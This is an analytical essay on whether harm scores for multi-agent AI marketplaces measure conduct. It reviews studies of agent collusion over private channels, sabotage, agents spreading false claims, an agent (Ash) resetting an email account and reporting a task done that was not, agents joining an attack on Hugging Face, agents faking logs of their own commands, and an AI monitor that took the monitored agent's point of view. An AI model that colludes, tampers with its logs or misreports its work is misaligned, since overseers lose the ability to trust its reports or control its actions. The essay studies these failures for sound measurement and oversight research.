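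Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that there is a gap between safety-conscious language and safety-maximizing behavior. But they measured a gap between language and the score, which is evidence about behavior only if the score measures behavior correctly. The difference may also be due to chance, since no comparison in the study was significant after correction. Researchers could easily test whether tone affects the score by rewriting the cautious messages in a neutral tone, without changing the agents' actions, and scoring the messages again.

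### Instructions that nobody may have obeyed

10a Labs found 3,378 malicious posts on Moltbook and grouped them into 74 classes of behavior. It writes that the labels reflect the risk in the content "rather than verified intent". A post that tells agents to run a dangerous command counts as malicious no matter how many agents obey it.

Writing such a post is an act, so the count measures something about the authors' conduct, but it doesn't measure what readers do. If 50 agents read each post and one reader in 1,000 runs the command, the posts lead to about 170 dangerous commands. If one reader in 50 runs it, they lead to about 3,400. The share of malicious posts is 1.48% in both cases. It would also stay at 1.48% if every owner set their agent never to run commands from strangers, even though that would prevent nearly all the damage from these commands.

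The count therefore measures exposure well but damage poorly. To connect the two, researchers could run copies of popular agents on isolated machines, show them a sample of the posts, and count the commands they run.

### When a good predictor misleads

One reply to the objection is that every measurement needs categories. A lawyer who checks a summary against a contract needs a rule for whether a misspelled company name counts as an error. Hard labels, soft labels and the ground truth all depend on such rules, so using a taxonomy doesn't in itself disqualify a score. Because the score depends on the taxonomy's definitions, evaluators should publish them and keep them fixed when comparing one month with another.

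For some uses, a proxy doesn't have to capture conduct if it predicts outcomes. An insurer estimating next month's claims can use any signal that predicts them, including tone.

Calibrated soft labels can still mislead an operator who wants to know whether a rule change reduced harm. Suppose half of all hires go to curt agents, whose work is harmful 30% of the time, and half to friendly agents, whose work is harmful 10% of the time. A label based only on tone would assign harm probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. It would be calibrated, and its average of 0.2 would match the true rate of harm. If the operator then tells every agent to be friendly, and they change their tone but not their work, the average label falls to 0.1 while 20% of hires are still harmful.

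Calibration on past hires can't rule this out, because the label in the example passes that check. The operator needs to know why the label predicts harm, or at least whether it would still predict it after the agents change how they write.

### Four tests of what a score measures

Social scientists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies the idea to computer systems. It distinguishes a *construct*, such as a defendant's risk of committing another crime, from the observable data used to estimate it, such as arrests. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, that group's risk scores will be higher even if its members commit no more crimes. Harm among agents is also a construct, and the observable data used to estimate it are rework and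 rejections.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as something that researchers build up from several kinds of evidence, not as a single pass or fail. Four tests suit a marketplace:

| Test | What the operator does | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with independent measures | Compares the labels with lawyers' checks of the same hires | High and low labels have similar harm rates |
| Separation from style | Rewrites messages in another tone without changing the work | The labels move |
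| Prediction of later damage | Follows hires for a year and records refunds and legal claims | Claims are as common after low harm probabilities as after high ones |
| Response to a known change in conduct | Plants serious errors in half of a set of test jobs | The labels hardly move |

The independent measure has to use different evidence, because another AI judge that reads the same messages could respond to the same tone and agree for the wrong reason. A lawyer who reads the contract itself is less likely to make that mistake.

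The style and known-change tests are most useful together. If planted errors raise the average harm probability by 0.03 and a change of tone raises it by 0.02, the operator can't interpret a rise of 0.02 in the live market. If planted errors raise it by 0.40, the effect of tone hardly matters.

There is little evidence so far that SWARM's score captures conduct rather than classification. Aiersilan and Savitt don't report comparing it with independently judged outcomes or later losses. The results for safety-prompted agents suggest that the agents' style may affect the score. The score does change when the researchers switch from honest to adversarial scripts, but the switch changes the signals directly, so the score would almost certainly change too.

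### Scoring actions instead of messages

Researchers can avoid the problem of tone by scoring what agents do. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied *collusion*, in which some members of a team secretly work towards their own goal. They gave teams of language-model agents shared tasks, such as dividing up software tickets or moving patients between hospitals, and opened a private channel between two of the agents. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. A separate measure used only the agents' choices.

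That measure starts from *regret*, the best reward an agent could have got by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it did get. In this made-up example, agents A and B share the private channel:

| Agent | Reward | Best possible reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The average regret is 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C and D. The difference, 2.5, is the *coalition advantage*. A more polite or cautious message can change it only if somebody acts on it.

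Nakamura and colleagues also distinguish an agent's instructions from its conduct. They write λ for the weight an agent puts on a hidden goal, from 0 for full cooperation to 1 for ignoring the shared task. They use one value of λ for what the prompt asks for and another for how the agent behaves. SWARM's scripted agents have no such separation, because an agent's type determines both its instructions and its conduct.

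The researchers tested 19 models with ordinary prompts and with prompts that told the pair to maximize its own reward, and compared both with a team that had no private channel:

| | Ordinary prompts | Prompts to favor the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Both measures respond to a known change in the instructions, a kind of evidence SWARM lacks. But models that collude more by one measure don't tend to collude more by the other. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.24 with ordinary prompts and −0.14 with the other prompts. With so few models, both figures are compatible with no relationship, but a strong positive correlation is very unlikely.

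Some agents used their messages to plan collusion but then made ordinary choices, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent. A label computed from messages would wrongly flag the first group and miss the second. Writing style may partly explain this mismatch between messages and conduct. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote tersely, and its judge score didn't change when it got a private channel. Models whose scores rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote at greater length and less directly.

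### What regret leaves out

Measuring regret still requires categories, and the most important is collusion. Nakamura and colleagues call a group collusive if its choices lower the team's total reward by at least a set amount, compared with normal operation. This definition doesn't require a plan or a hidden goal, so two agents whose mistakes lower the reward by that much would also count as collusive.

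The result for ordinary prompts has a similar weakness. If the private channel had no effect, random variation would still raise the advantage in about half of the models, and in 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that most models collude without being told to. An extra channel can also help two agents coordinate better, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of more communication. In their example of an unprompted message, an agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills and proposes to "avoid duplicates and cover more ground", which would be good teamwork on an open channel.

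The choice of regret measure also determines which harms are counted. In the hospital task, one agent controlled the shared supplies. When that agent was part of a group that secretly favored its own members, the team's overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as with honest agents. The scheme was visible only in how the rewards were divided. When such a group sabotaged the team at its own expense, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30, but the coalition advantage would not have detected the sabotage, because the saboteurs lost out too.

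Failed attempts are even harder to detect this way. Groups without the supply agent had fewer ways to do damage, and saboteurs running on the model Kimi K2 raised overall regret to only 0.07, within the range for honest teams. In a scheduling task, agents spread a false claim that a colleague was away. The more agents repeated it, the more the others believed it, but the team's total reward changed much less. An operator needs agents' messages as well as their choices to know what they tried to do.

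These calculations also require a shared objective and a list of suspects. The two sellers that keep prices at $122 share no task with their buyers, so an operator would first have to decide what the market should maximize. A marketplace with 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 250 of them even if none colluded. Nakamura and colleagues avoid both problems by writing the objective and choosing the pair themselves.

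### Records of what agents did

Another approach is to run agents on real software and examine what happened to it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own machines, email accounts and long-term memory, and let them run commands. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The team could compare the agents' messages and logs with the state of the machines, and in several cases an agent reported finishing a task that it had not finished.

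In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner told an agent named Ash a made-up password as a secret, and later asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole email account, asked for confirmation, and got it twice. Ash then announced that the reset was complete, without properly verifying that the secret was gone. It had disabled its own email client, so its owner could no longer use Ash for email.

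A score computed from the conversation could easily miss this. If the system recorded the task as complete, with no rework or rejections and an engagement signal of 0.3, SWARM's formula would give *p* = 0.85, the same as for the wrong contract summary. The machine's state is better evidence because Ash's report can't change it.

The records still don't provide a harm rate. Shapira and colleagues write that they wanted to establish that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. They chose what to attack and which cases to report, and they ignored the software's advice against letting strangers talk to an agent. The study therefore has no denominator that would turn its eleven cases into a rate for ordinary use.

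People also have to classify what the records contain, and they can classify the same logs differently. The study's website has 16 cases, and its timeline labels four of them "defensive". In a note, Bau Lab (2026), the research group behind the site, credits the agents with acting correctly in six, and objects that the paper sometimes calls these "failed experiments" because the attacks didn't go as planned.

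Two of the six are hard to classify. In one, an agent named Jarvis exposed personal information by accident and then refused requests to alter the data, so a single label would have to cover both a leak and a refusal. In the other, two agents rejected an attacker impersonating their owner, but Bau Lab describes their way of verifying the owner's identity as circular. This case should score better on outcomes than on conduct, and an operator has to decide which score to use.

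### Counting the agents that joined an attack

Classification is harder to check when there are too many records for people to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, reported that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

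OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, most of which it had found by searching for the text that marked messages on the board. METR then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search all of them for agents that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack. Looking online for exposed Hugging Face passwords was enough for an agent to be counted. A narrower definition, such as using a stolen password, would have given a smaller count from the same transcripts.

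The share also depends on the comparison group. The 700 agents are 58% of those that used the board, but at most 3.5% of all the agents in these tests, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and traced 99 to agents in its collection. Ordinary classification errors probably matter less than they would for a rare harm. If the model correctly classified 90% of participants and 90% of the other board users, a count of 700 would mean the true number was about 725.

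Systematic errors are more worrying. GPT-5.6 Sol often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second review by an AI agent suggested that the first had, if anything, exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. About 5% of the attackers were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

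Searches also tend to find only the behavior somebody has thought to define. An early search for deception missed that agents were faking the records of their own commands, so that transcripts showed commands or results that differed from what had happened. METR later added a search for tampering and found at least 96 cases. All were small experiments that were easy to spot, but they show that a log of actions can be as open to manipulation as a friendly message. Operators who rely on logs need to keep them where agents can't alter them.

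Even complete and accurate records may not predict what an agent will do elsewhere. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its current patients. It must then choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has done and seen so far. Under one, the expected success rates for the new patients are 20% for the first treatment and 80% for the second, while under the other they are 80% and 40%. The AI's choice would therefore depend on which beliefs it holds, and nobody could tell that from its record.

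Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions in a new setting, but often can't narrow the possibilities down to one. A marketplace that handles contracts and starts to handle medical claims should therefore repeat the four tests on the claims, even if its score passed all of them on contracts.
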